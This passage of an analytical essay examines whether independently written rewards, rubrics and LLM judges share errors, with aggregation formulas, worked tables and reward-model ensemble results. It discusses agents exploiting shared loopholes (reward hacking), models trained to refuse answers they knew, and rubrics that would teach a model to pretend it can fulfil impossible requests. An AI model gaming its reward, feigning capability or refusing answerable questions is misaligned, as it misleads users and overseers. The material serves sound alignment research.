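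The organiser can describe hard cases more fully in the brief and test them more often, which should reduce everyone's failures on them. Bishop thinks measurements of a program are a promising way to predict where its difficult parts are. Otherwise, the organiser needs writers who find different cases hard.

### What forced diversity gains and costs

Littlewood and Strigini recommend introducing forced diversity as early as possible, because even experienced organisations have weaker defences against errors in requirements than against errors in code. For rewards, giving writers different briefs or features is therefore more promising than having them code the same formula in different ways.

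One promising arrangement is for one person to write the main reward and another to write a simpler check on the result. In the parcel example, the main reward could measure delivery speed while the check rejects any run in which a parcel falls. Littlewood and Strigini find such designs attractive for software because the two tasks require different thinking and the checker can be simpler. But if both people work from a brief that doesn't mention that the parcels are fragile, the second person may not write that check.

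Salako and Strigini extend Littlewood and Miller's result about mixed pairs to developers who share influences such as tests. If pairs from either method alone would fail together equally often, a pair that mixes the two methods is still no more likely to fail together.

In practice, one method is likely to be worse, and the designer may not know which. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, study this problem for pairs of programs in which one good program is enough. To apply their calculation to rewards, let method A produce an invalid reward with probability q_A and method B with a higher probability q_B, and let k = q_A/q_B. With one writer per method, both rewards are invalid with probability

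q_A × q_B = k × q_B².

If the writers instead choose their own methods, and each picks A with probability α, both rewards are invalid with probability

(αk + 1 − α)² × q_B².

Free choice is better only if α is greater than 1/(1 + √k). For example, suppose ranking complete runs produces an invalid reward 5% of the time and scoring single states does so 50% of the time. Then k is 0.1, and free choice is better only if each writer picks the better method more than 76% of the time.

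| How the two writers work | Probability that both rewards are invalid |
|---|---|
| One uses each method | 2.5% |
| Each chooses freely, with a 50% chance of picking the better method | 7.6% |
| Each chooses freely, with a 90% chance of picking the better method | 0.9% |
| Both use the better method | 0.25% |

Forced diversity therefore protects a designer who does not know which method is better. For a designer who does know, it produces ten times as many pairs in which both rewards are invalid, in this example, as using the better method for both. However, this comparison assumes the worst case, in which two invalid rewards always fail together. Using two methods could still be the better choice if their weak points differ enough.

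In real programs, mixing languages can reduce shared failures without making the faults less alike. Popov and colleagues compared C and Pascal programs for one contest problem, looking only at those that failed on at most 1% of inputs. About 21% of the C programs and 10% of the Pascal programs had faults. Of the pairs with one program in each language, 1.6% failed together on at least one input, compared with 2.3% of pairs chosen without regard to language. But when both programs in a pair were faulty, 24% of the mixed pairs never failed together, compared with 40% of the others. Mixing languages helped because every mixed pair included a program in the more reliable language.

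A second, independently written version gives less protection for rewards than for reactor shutdown systems. Either of two shutdown systems can stop a reactor, even if no one knows which one is right. An agent that receives one valid and one invalid reward may follow the invalid one, depending on how the designer combines them.

### Structured reward design

Two methods from 2026 try to make individual writers more reliable by giving them a fixed procedure. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) ask the writer to list objectives and keep asking why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain. The writer then chooses measurable outcomes for each objective and uses a cause-and-effect diagram to drop redundant outcomes. Someone then compares pairs of hypothetical outcomes, and an algorithm sets the weights from their answers.

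Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two language models for the first stage. One plays a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator, and they agree on a list of features. Comparisons of imagined runs then determine the features' weights. In an insulin task, a language model labelled these comparisons using a realistic description of the objectives. The resulting reward had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true reward, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a model wrote directly from the same description.

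The method did not always beat direct writing. For one traffic objective, it scored close to zero while direct writing scored 0.27, and with a much more detailed description both scored about 0.2. More detail often did little to improve direct writing. In the insulin task, direct writing scored 0.21 with the very detailed description and 0.16 with no description of the objectives. A more detailed description may therefore not be enough to correct a writer's errors.

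Structured methods could lower each writer's error rate and still make the remaining errors more alike. This is an inference, since neither paper tests whether several writers fail together. Both methods calculate a run's total reward as

w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ,

where each Φ is the run's total for one feature and each w is its weight. If two runs have the same feature totals, they get the same reward whatever the weights are. Writers who share a feature list therefore share everything it leaves out, even if they choose their weights separately. For instance, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measurable stand-in for collisions. A car that brushes against a pedestrian at walking pace may barely register on this measure, and every writer who adopted it would have the same blind spot.

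A method that makes writers' errors more similar can still be worthwhile if it makes each writer fail less often. In the rough estimate for Hungry Thirsty, the experts' rewards failed 35% of the time, and two of them failed together about 16% of the time. If a structured method reduced individual failures to 10% but made every writer fail on exactly the same cases, the joint rate would be 10%. Joint failures would be less common even though the errors would be completely dependent, but a second writer would add nothing.

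As a possible compromise, writers could choose objectives and features separately and share only the procedure for setting weights. Before training, they could compare their lists and investigate anything that appears on only one. For measures that an agent could exploit, Shi and Knox give the related advice to use several, so that exploiting all of them at once requires behaviour close to what the designer wants. But comparing lists, like comparing programs, won't reveal an omission that every writer makes, such as forgetting pedestrians.

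## Do language models that write or judge rewards make the same errors?

Language models can write ten reward specifications in minutes, so a designer no longer needs ten people to write them. But when different language models wrote ordinary programs, the programs often failed on the same inputs. There is less evidence about rewards.

One way language models supply rewards is by writing reward code. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of a robot task, then writes a reward function. One of its functions for turning an object in a robot hand adds 0.5 times a score for the object's orientation and 0.3 times a score for keeping the fingertips close, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast.

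A model can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good output. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Or a model can act as a judge and score outputs directly. In the experiments in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge reads a trivia question and an answer, and the model in training earns a point if the judge accepts the answer.

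### Reward code by GPT-4 and by people

*Eureka* compared machine-written and human-written rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, the system trained an agent on each, and GPT-4 then revised the best one. The final rewards matched or beat the task designers' rewards on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other.

On the first set, *Eureka* also reports that most correlations between the values of the machine-written and human-written rewards were weak, and that they were weaker on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative even though the machine-written reward performed much better.

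These correlations are between rewards, not errors. Suppose one reward for a delivery robot scores speed and another scores battery use. The two may barely correlate even though both fail to penalize broken parcels. A correct reward and a faulty one can also correlate weakly, because only one of them is wrong. The search also kept whichever rewards scored best on the task metric, so they provide little evidence about the mistakes GPT-4 makes when nobody can check its work.

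*Eureka* makes its own independence assumption. The paper argues that because GPT-4 generates the 16 functions separately, the probability that all of them have bugs falls exponentially with their number. That holds for a single task, but differences in difficulty between tasks undermine it, as they do for programs. If a function has a bug 10% of the time on half of the tasks and 90% of the time on the other half, all 16 will have bugs about 9% of the time. If bugs were independent at the average rate of 50%, this would happen only about once in 65,000 attempts.

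In the experiments, every set of 16 reward functions included at least one that ran without crashing. But a function that runs can still reward the wrong thing, so finding the good one requires a task metric.

### Rubrics that omit the same things

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 1,147 pairs of responses, asking each model to pick the response that people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one condition, the model first wrote its own rubric from the request. In another, it used a rubric that human experts had written without seeing the responses.

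| Model | Correct with its own rubric | Correct with a human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The models were much better at applying a good rubric than at writing one. In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will yield in savings over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards a correct calculation from an invented rate of 3%. In another, a user wants a program that converts every possible SQL query to a different format. The experts wanted the response to admit that this is unrealistic, while the model's rubric required particular software libraries. Training on rubrics like these would teach a model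 to pretend it can fulfill requests that it can't.

Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not improve accuracy. In a comparison of five rubric-writing methods, the rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. If each rubric missed half of them independently, four rubrics together would miss about 6%. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. This is probably because each model kept omitting the same criteria, although irrelevant ones may also have offset some gains.

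The results on safety requests are the best sign that models share errors. Rubrics written by three models, using various methods, led to the right choice on only 25% to 39% of these pairs, compared with at least 89% for human rubrics. At such error rates, a majority vote is unlikely to help.

Zhang and colleagues do not report results that show how often two models failed on the same pair. They also selected pairs in which the worse response looked better, for instance because it was longer or more confident, so models probably share fewer errors on ordinary requests.

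### Tests written by several models

Tests serve as rewards when a model learns to program, and models that write these tests also share weaknesses. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) asked 13 models for tests that expose faulty programs. Their tests caught 33% to 52% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 16% to 28% of those that were too slow. Every model was worse at catching slow programs, so many slow programs might still pass even if the models' tests were combined.

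*TAM-Eval* (2026), which had models repair and update existing tests, found that the models generally failed on the same files, and that only a few files caused just one or two models to fail. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) found 151 errors in tests from three tools. All three tools wrote tests that expected the wrong result, while only Amazon Q Developer produced badly indented code. This fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion that slips vary between programmers but many programmers share the same misconceptions.

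### Judges that apply the same rubric

Even when people write the rubric, the models that apply it may misjudge the same outputs. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same 5,003 scoring decisions to three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and to two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed list of answers and write no text, a difference in design that might have led to different mistakes.

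Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge the 84 cases that made up Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets with graded scales. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. This baseline is how often each judge gives the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human score, so it already allows for judges that are harsh in general. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Neither more reasoning nor a more expensive model changed the pattern, and no panel that took the median verdict was reliably better than the best single judge.

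Some of these shared errors may not be errors. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The judges also worked from rewritten criteria, while the raters had each dataset's original instructions. If the rewritten criteria left out scoring conventions from those instructions, all the judges would miss them, just as reward writers miss whatever their brief omits.

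The wording of a rubric has a large effect on agreement between judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) asked models how severe errors in clinical notes were and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Two models from the same family scored 0.18 without a detailed rubric, while two from different families scored 0.66 with one. A shared rubric therefore did more to align the judges than a shared developer, though the higher score comes from a larger set of cases.

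A vague brief may lower agreement between judges. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), two models scored responses based on one sentence about what a user wanted to hear. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.44, compared with 0.75 for a more concrete measure. But the first comparison was between Claude and a small Llama model, and the second was between Claude and GPT-4.1-mini, so the choice of models could explain part of the difference. Lower agreement also does not mean independent errors, because two judges can disagree about writing style and still both overlook a false claim.

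### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Much larger studies exist outside reward design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
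|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace, 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| Helm, 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One reason could be that the questions strong models still get wrong are those with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. This measure shows how alike two models' mistakes are, not how often both make one. Strong models can still fail together less often because each makes fewer mistakes.

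Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task closer to reward scoring. They measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If such a judge supplied the rewards, it would reinforce the mistakes it shares with the model in training.

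Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work, and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

That conclusion is too strong, because of how the errors are calculated. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. Suppose two programs picked forecasts at random between 0 and 1, and half of the questions resolved yes. The variance of the outcomes would be 1/4 and that of each program's forecasts 1/12, so the correlation between their errors would be

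(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two random number generators would score almost as high as the three models did. A fair comparison with people would have to use the same questions and calculation. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of 11 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. If the models had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

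The average model scored only 74.6%, and the majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so voting would help someone who did not know which model to trust, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If all 15 had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time, so the result does not support the paper's inference that the models collectively know the answers. Some of the hardest questions were defective or incomplete. Several referred to a document that the models did not have, and one had "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer option.

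A small set of results suggests that different models don't always make the same errors. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini over repeated runs of four open-ended tasks. On one task the correlations were negative, from −0.45 to −0.20. On two others they were between 0.05 and 0.18, and on a route-planning problem they were between 0.38 and 0.50. But each correlation comes from a single task, so it leaves out differences in difficulty between tasks. Those differences are the source of dependence in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and they could still make the models fail on the same tasks.

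### Which errors a trained model inherits from its judge

A judge's mistake matters more if the trained model applies it to new situations. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs. They taught two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

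At their normal settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models rarely learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made each judge stricter. In one condition, it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. On one dataset, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepted only 35% of them had to reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The results therefore depend heavily on which right answers the judge rejected.

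One judge rejected 11 of the 12 right answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of them, so it had not forgotten most of the answers. To check the cause, they built a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the 12 training answers. Llama's refusal rate was 5% when the grader accepted all 12 and 90% when it rejected them all.

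Mistakes about individual answers spread much less to new questions. On the training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the model it had trained. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, or 9% of the original effect. For wrong answers that all the judges accepted, about 26% of the effect carried over. A model can recognise a former state in a new question, but it can't tell from a new question that the judge once made an isolated mistake. Answer style also carried over. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions.

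A jury therefore has trouble correcting the errors that spread most. On the same dataset, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. With a majority vote of five judges at the strict setting, Qwen still refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused to name 95%. Standard measures would not reveal this, because overall accuracy and the share of unanswered questions looked the same as they did after equally strict random rejections.

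The jury was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a looser setting, it rejected only two to four of the 12 former-state answers, while comparable single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a model with this looser jury, so its effect on refusals is unknown. Models trained with a single stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, refused none of the capitals they had known.

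### From answering questions to writing rewards

These studies support the idea that different models share errors, but it is uncertain whether this extends to writing rewards. Multiple-choice tests supply the wrong answers, so two models can easily pick the same one. A model that writes reward code has to produce its own mistake, and there are many more ways to choose the weights in a formula than to choose among four options. But the rubric writers in Zhang and colleagues' study were also free to write anything, and models from different companies all did poorly.

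A reward writer can also test its work. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 received training results before it revised a reward. These results can help correct a badly chosen weight, but they would not correct an omission that the task metric shares. Some of the models in these studies are also old. A current model might write a valid reward for Hungry Thirsty every time, leaving no failures to correlate.

The inference that models share errors is most convincing for judges, because Rao and Callison-Burch, as well as Yue and Vance, measured those shared errors directly. It is reasonable for rubrics, where the evidence suggests common omissions but includes no case-by-case comparison. It is weakest for reward code, because nobody appears to have published an experiment that has several models write reward functions for the same tasks and uses a hidden task metric to measure how often they fail together. The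 inference would weaken if such an experiment found joint failures close to the rate expected under independence, especially on tasks whose brief leaves something important unstated. It would also weaken if the models failed together but in opposite directions, so that combining their rewards cancelled the errors.

### People or more models

If models omit the same criteria, a human writer may add more than another model would. The human rubrics in Zhang and colleagues' study raised every model's accuracy by at least 22 percentage points. But the models used these rubrics instead of their own, so the result shows that people wrote better rubrics and doesn't show that combining human and model rubrics works best.

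*Eureka* had GPT-4 improve human-written rewards on a selection of two-handed robot tasks. On every task, the improved reward beat both the human reward and the one GPT-4 had written from scratch. The paper suggests that people are good at identifying what matters and less good at turning it into a formula. The result supports dividing the work between people and models, but it is not evidence about whether separate writers make the same errors, because GPT-4 had seen the human reward before it began.

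People may also notice different problems than models do. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had models look for reward hacking in 517 records of coding work. The best model scored 63% on detection. All the models were worse at recognising hacks that depended on the meaning of the work than hacks visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both. The comparison favours people somewhat, because human reviewers chose which records to include.

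Human errors can resemble the models' errors, however. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with the bias of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed and found a correlation of 0.87. Five data points are very few, but models that learn from human writing could well pick up human biases. People who consult a chatbot before writing a reward may also pick up its biases. Spiro found no clear sign of this among forecasters after ChatGPT's release, but the study was too small to rule it out.

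*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a language model writes tests after seeing faulty code, the tests tend to repeat the code's faults. A person who starts from a model's draft rubric might likewise accept its omissions, so it is safer to list criteria before reading the draft.

Even a person with different blind spots has little influence on a panel that decides by majority. If nine models reward an invented interest rate and one person objects, the panel still rewards it. Replacing a model with a person helps only if the person's reward has enough weight to change the result, or if the designer investigates whenever the person and the models disagree.

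## What is gained by combining specifications whose errors are correlated?

Two writers who share some of their mistakes are still more useful than one. When an organiser averages their rewards, a short formula gives the size of the gain.

### The effective number of writers

Suppose that n writers score the same behaviours, and that each score is the behaviour's true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ², and any two writers' errors have correlation ρ. The average of the n errors then has variance

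[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The first term in the brackets is the sum of the writers' own variances, and the second is the sum of the covariances between them. Uncorrelated errors would give σ²/n. The group is therefore as precise as

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent writers, which is its effective number. If ρ is positive, this number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many writers join.

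The limit exists because averaging shrinks the part of each error that is individual but not the part that all the writers share. ρ is the fraction of the variance that is shared.

| Writers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

The 0.77 is the correlation Spiro reported between three language models' forecasting errors. The way Spiro calculated it makes it too high, so the last column is a pessimistic case.

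Measured values for language models acting as judges mostly lie between these two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges built from five small open models and found an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.2 independent judges, with a ceiling of about 2.6.

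A group with a high effective number can still often be wrong. On 400 pairs of responses, a majority vote of the three strong models in the study by Hossain and colleagues was correct 93% of the time. The ten small judges had an effective number of 3.75 on the same pairs, but their vote was correct only 60% of the time, counting ties as errors.

### Where a vote helps

Voting improves results only on cases where most writers are right. The experts' rewards for Hungry Thirsty failed at a rate of 5/30 when food and water were in adjacent corners and 16/30 when they were in opposite corners. Suppose we draw writers independently from a population with these failure rates, and a combined reward fails in a placement whenever most of its members do. The last column weights the two kinds of placement equally.

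| Writers | Adjacent corners | Opposite corners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 53% | 35% |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 31% |
| 9 | 1% | 58% | 30% |
| 99 | Below 0.1% | 75% | 37% |

Nine writers do slightly better on average than three, but 99 do worse than one. The extra writers have almost nothing left to correct in the easy placements, and they make a wrong majority more likely in the hard ones. If every placement had a failure rate of 35%, a majority vote of nine independent writers would fail only 17% of the time.

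The usual argument for large panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote becomes nearly certain to be right as voters are added, provided that they vote independently and are each right more than half the time. Kohli estimated that the panel of nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time on questions about whether one sentence follows from another if the judges had erred independently. The panel was actually right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Two established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the estimate, even with access to the right answers.

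Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. Some errors in reward specifications written from a vague brief would be debatable too.

### Mean, median and minimum

The Manifund proposal's three main aggregation rules are the mean, median and minimum, and they respond differently to a single bad reward. The mean uses every score, so one very large number can outweigh the rest. Extreme scores have little effect on the median as long as most writers are about right. The minimum protects against overrating if even one writer does not overrate the behaviour, but it gives every writer a veto. If three writers score the intended behaviour 8, 8 and 1, the minimum ranks it below a mediocre behaviour that scores 5, 5 and 5.

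All three rules require comparable scales, because rescaling a reward function can change the best policy under a combination even though it leaves the function's own best policy unchanged. The table combines the Hungry Thirsty task metric, the rescaled copy that Booth and colleagues found to work well, and one expert's faulty thirst-penalty reward. Food and water are again nine steps apart.

| Reward or rule | Total for shuttling | Total for staying at the water |
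|---|---|---|
| Task metric | 45 | 0 |
| Rescaled task metric | 14.75 | −10 |
| Thirst penalty | −12.5 | 60 |
| Mean | 15.75 | 16.67 |
| Median | 14.75 | 0 |
| Minimum | −12.5 | −10 |

Two of the three rewards are valid, but only the median is higher for shuttling than for staying. The mean and the minimum are slightly higher for staying. Both margins would be large if the thirst penalty were ten times as large, with a mean of −22 for shuttling and 197 for staying. Such a difference in scale could easily occur, since the experts' highest rewards were 1 in some cases and 100 in another.

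An organiser can reduce the problem by putting all the rewards on a common scale. If each reward gives 1 to whichever of these two behaviours it originally scored higher and 0 to the other, the mean is 0.67 for shuttling and 0.33 for staying. The minimum is 0 for both, so it no longer ranks the wrong behaviour higher, but it can't identify the right one. In a real task, the organiser would have to choose example runs for setting the scale. Rescaling would magnify a reward that barely varies on those runs, including any error in it.

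It also matters whether the minimum is taken at each step or over the whole job. Suppose one writer gives 10 points for the first step of a job and none for the second, while another gives none for the first and 10 for the second. Taking the minimum at each step gives a total of 0, so the agent has no reason to do the job, whereas taking the minimum of the two totals gives 10.

### Why a learner makes shared errors worse

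A voter checks whatever inputs happen to come up. A learner searches for behaviours with high scores, and the highest scores tend to go to behaviours that the rewards overrate. In this invented example, three rewards score three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Private loophole | 18, 2, 2 | 7.3 | 2 | 2 |
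| Shared loophole | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An agent trained on the first reward alone would choose the private loophole. Each combination rule rejects it, though the mean does so only narrowly and would select it if the first reward gave it more than 20 points. The median and minimum would reject it however high that score was. Every rule selects the shared loophole, because nothing in the scores distinguishes it from excellent behaviour.

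The damage also depends on how many behaviours the agent searches. Suppose the agent picks the best-scoring of many equally good behaviours, and each writer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points and unrelated between behaviours. With three writers and ρ = 0.2, the best-scoring of 1,000 behaviours is overrated by about 22 points on average. With unlimited writers and the same ρ, the agent would have to search about a million behaviours to reach the same overrating. If the writers' errors were independent, unlimited writers would eliminate the overrating.

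*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction for groups of learned judges: search can exploit the part of the error that moves the group's mean. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more favorable to averaging, giving a rate at which it improves the reward when approximate rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. But an average of independent draws approaches the average of the population they come from, so if every reward in that population overvalues drinking, the average will too.

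An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour when one reward is easier to increase than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a learner with a main reward and an auxiliary one. Under rules that treat the two symmetrically, the learner ends up favouring the easier reward, which was never the one for correct answers in the settings studied.

### One designer and several environments

Some methods treat a written reward as evidence about what its writer wants, instead of averaging the numbers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) calls its method "independent reward design", but a single designer writes all the rewards, one for each training environment. The designer never has to balance every consideration at once. For example, one room might contain a vase and another a person.

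The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be written if it leads to good behaviour in its own environment. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces there, and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities across environments shows which true rewards best explain everything the designer wrote, and the robot plans with the average of the likely ones. This avoids much of the problem with scales, because two rewards that lead to the same behaviour count as the same evidence.

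In a gridworld study with 30 people and a robot-arm study with 60, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time on average than designing a single reward for all of them. It also reduced the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour in new environments by 70%. In follow-up studies with more varied tasks, the reductions were smaller, at 26% for time and 44% for the gap. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features.

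Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the written rewards are independent once the true reward is known. One person's misconception would violate this if it affected several rewards. Suppose each of five rewards favours one theory of the true reward over another by 3 to 1. The method treats them as combined evidence of 3⁵, or 243 to 1. If all five repeat one misunderstanding, the evidence is only 3 to 1, and the robot will be far too confident. The studies could not fully reveal this problem because Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path, which removed most chances to misunderstand the task. The benefit they found comes mainly from making each piece of the writer's work easier.

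### Two rewards that conflict

Multiplying evidence works badly when two sources contradict each other. If one reward indicates that Alice wants toast and another indicates that she wants cake, every candidate for the true reward makes at least one of them very unlikely. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, want the agent to become less certain here, so that it can keep its options available and ask.

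Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines two rewards by simulating an agent that sometimes follows one and sometimes the other, then finding a single reward that would explain this mixture of behaviour. Repeating this with different proportions produces a range of possible true rewards. Because the method works with behaviour, a writer gains less influence by using bigger numbers than they would if the rewards were added. In a small cooking environment, adding the rewards always let a larger reward for toast overwhelm a smaller one for cake. With MIRD, the agent more often made dough, which is useful for both, although it sometimes did nothing.

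Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward MIRD produces is at least as good, judged by the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards. The guarantee is modest because combining two bad rewards can still produce bad behaviour. If both lead to the same amount of something, such as drinking, every reward MIRD produces leads to that amount too.

A second version, MIRD-IF, assumes that errors affect each feature's weight separately and independently in the two rewards, so it allows for every combination of the two writers' weights. If one writer gives cake, toast and pasta weights of 3, 0 and 1, and the other gives 0, 3 and 1, MIRD-IF also allows for 0, 0 and 1. An agent using MIRD-IF therefore saves its flour in case the true goal is pasta, whereas an agent using MIRD makes dough and can no longer make pasta.

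The gain from combining two specifications depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a reward has eight weights and two writers each get any given weight wrong 10% of the time. If the writers err independently, the chance that every weight is right in at least one specification is 0.99⁸, or 92%. If they always get the same weights wrong, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%. When both get a weight wrong, no combination of their weights contains the right one.

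### Ensembles of learned reward models

The largest body of evidence on combining rewards comes from reward models, neural networks trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. An ensemble of these models is like a group of writers who all learned from the same examples.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. It used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. It compared combining the five models' scores by their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance, which penalises disagreement between the models.

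One experiment combined the scores of several reward models by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean less a penalty for variance, then picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Searching through more responses never made the chosen ones worse under the minimum or the variance penalty, but eventually did under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules gave better final responses than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. When the language model was instead trained with reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented reward hacking only if combined with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Using five reward models instead of four usually improved results little.

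Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used preferences and labels from people. They compared ensembles whose members started from the same pretrained network with ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Separate pretraining made the members more diverse. In one test, they used reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries of a Reddit post, then compared it with a summary from the original model. The chosen summary was better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% with one that did not.

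Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors, and reinforcement learning exploited them. About 8% of the example responses from a helpful assistant contained lists, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, probably because they extrapolated in the same way to text unlike their training data.

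The choice of rule made little difference in this study. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Eisenstein and colleagues also encountered the scale problem. Preference data determine only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so each reward model can add its own constant to every score for that prompt. The researchers had to train the models to keep their scores near zero for a median or minimum to be meaningful.

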